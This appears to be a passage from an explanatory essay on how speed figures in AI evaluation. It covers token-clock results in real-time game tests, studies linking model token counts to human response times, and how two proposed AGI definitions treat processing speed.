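Tang and colleagues used a "token clock" to try to remove the part of speed that money can buy. In this version of their test, the world advances one second for every 64 tokens a model writes, however long the chip takes to write them. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 14% in real time and 70% with the world paused. The speed of the service therefore explains some of the real-time loss, but much of the loss remains when only the number of tokens matters. At low effort, Opus wrote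 less and completed 44%. Kimi K3 instead did better at high effort, completing 36% compared with 24% at low effort. Differences of that size on 50 tasks could partly be due to chance.

The token clock also changed the ranking. Two models built for live conversation had competed fairly well in real time, but all four ordinary models beat them once every token counted as the same amount of time, which suggests that fast service had helped the conversational models. The token clock isn't entirely neutral, because it assigns the same time to a token from a huge model as to one from a tiny model, although the huge model does far more computation.

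*OmniGameArena* (2026) includes the model's computation time in its measurement. It pauses the game, measures how long the model takes, and then lets the game run for that long before carrying out the action. It leaves out models whose measured times include queues or network delays, which matter to users but aren't part of the model.

### Token counts and human response times

Token counts may have something in common with human thinking time. A 2025 study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning and found that models generated more tokens on the problems that took people longer. This was true both within each kind of problem and across kinds, so models also used more tokens on the kinds that took people longer. Evelina Fedorenko, a brain scientist at MIT, led the research, according to MIT News.

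Human response times and model token counts might rise together only because long questions take people longer to read and lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems in which people and models chose the better explanation. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times, at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for length, human times still tracked the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used.

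A model's token count isn't a reliable stand-in for human thinking time on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people and models on 50 items made from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but the study found no general match across the models. Invented words may be a special case, because people respond to how a word sounds and what real words it resembles.

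Where token counts do match human response times, the match depends on the problems, not on the machine's speed. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and writes 500 tokens on an easy problem and 5,000 on a hard one. The problems take it 10 and 100 seconds, or 5 and 50 seconds on a chip twice as fast. The token counts are the same on both chips, so their correlation with human times is also the same. In the response-time formula for people, the finding concerns β, the time an item requires, not τ, the speed of whoever is answering. It therefore gives no reason to think that a faster machine is more intelligent.

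The match doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which studied decisions about what content to allow online, stresses that such correlations don't establish a link between the underlying procedures. For example, a long multiplication takes more steps than a short one by any method. The match also doesn't depend on how much reasoning the user asks for, at least in the two GPT-OSS models that *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested at different effort settings.

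The finding is more useful for measuring the level of AI performance. Testers often grade tasks by how long people take to do them, as in the 50% time horizon. If models also need more work on the problems that take people longer, there is more reason to use human time as a measure of difficulty for models.

### Speed in definitions of general intelligence

Anyone comparing a machine's intelligence with a person's has to decide whether to count speed. Two recent proposed definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, make opposite choices.

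*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) counts speed as one of ten domains of ability, along with reasoning, knowledge, several kinds of memory and others. It builds on the scheme of abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a total score of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

The speed domain covers simple tasks, as most of Carroll's speed factors did. Its ten abilities include reading, writing and basic arithmetic at speed, reacting to a signal, and moving a pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 out of 10 for speed, while their total scores were 27 and 57. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that both models passed the same three abilities and scored zero on the other seven, so on this measure all the progress between them was in other domains.

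Adding the domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Thorndike and colleagues had avoided such a trade-off between speed and level. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also objects to such trade-offs and combines the same ten scores in a way that penalises weak domains. GPT-5's score then falls from 57 to about 24, partly because it scored low on speed and partly because it got no points for storing long-term memories.

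*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on each of ten "cognitive faculties", such as perception, learning and reasoning. It leaves speed out of the ten because speed is only partly cognitive. A system solves a problem sooner if it picks a good strategy or quickly connects the problem to something it knows, but its speed also depends on hardware and the network. The paper still recommends measuring speed on tasks of every kind, because a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a software fault in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

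Reporting speed separately suits machines better, because a single total can't show whether a gain came from a better model or a faster chip. Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that they set out to describe what an educated adult can do, which includes doing simple things quickly. Their speed score would still miss much of what went wrong in the real-time games, because a model can react quickly to a signal and still spend too long on a harder decision.

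Burnell's approach doesn't exclude speed entirely either. People and machines are supposed to do the same tasks under the same conditions, so if a task has a time limit, speed will affect the score for whatever faculty the task tests. The framework also judges the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and much the same could be said of a faster chip.

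Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a machine with a human-level mind that was "literally slow" because it ran on weak hardware. If it failed every speed test, Hendrycks's definition would give it at most 90 points, so it wouldn't count as AGI however good its answers were. A faster computer might be enough to earn the missing points. Burnell's framework could rate the same machine as equal to people in all ten faculties on untimed tasks and record its speed separately.
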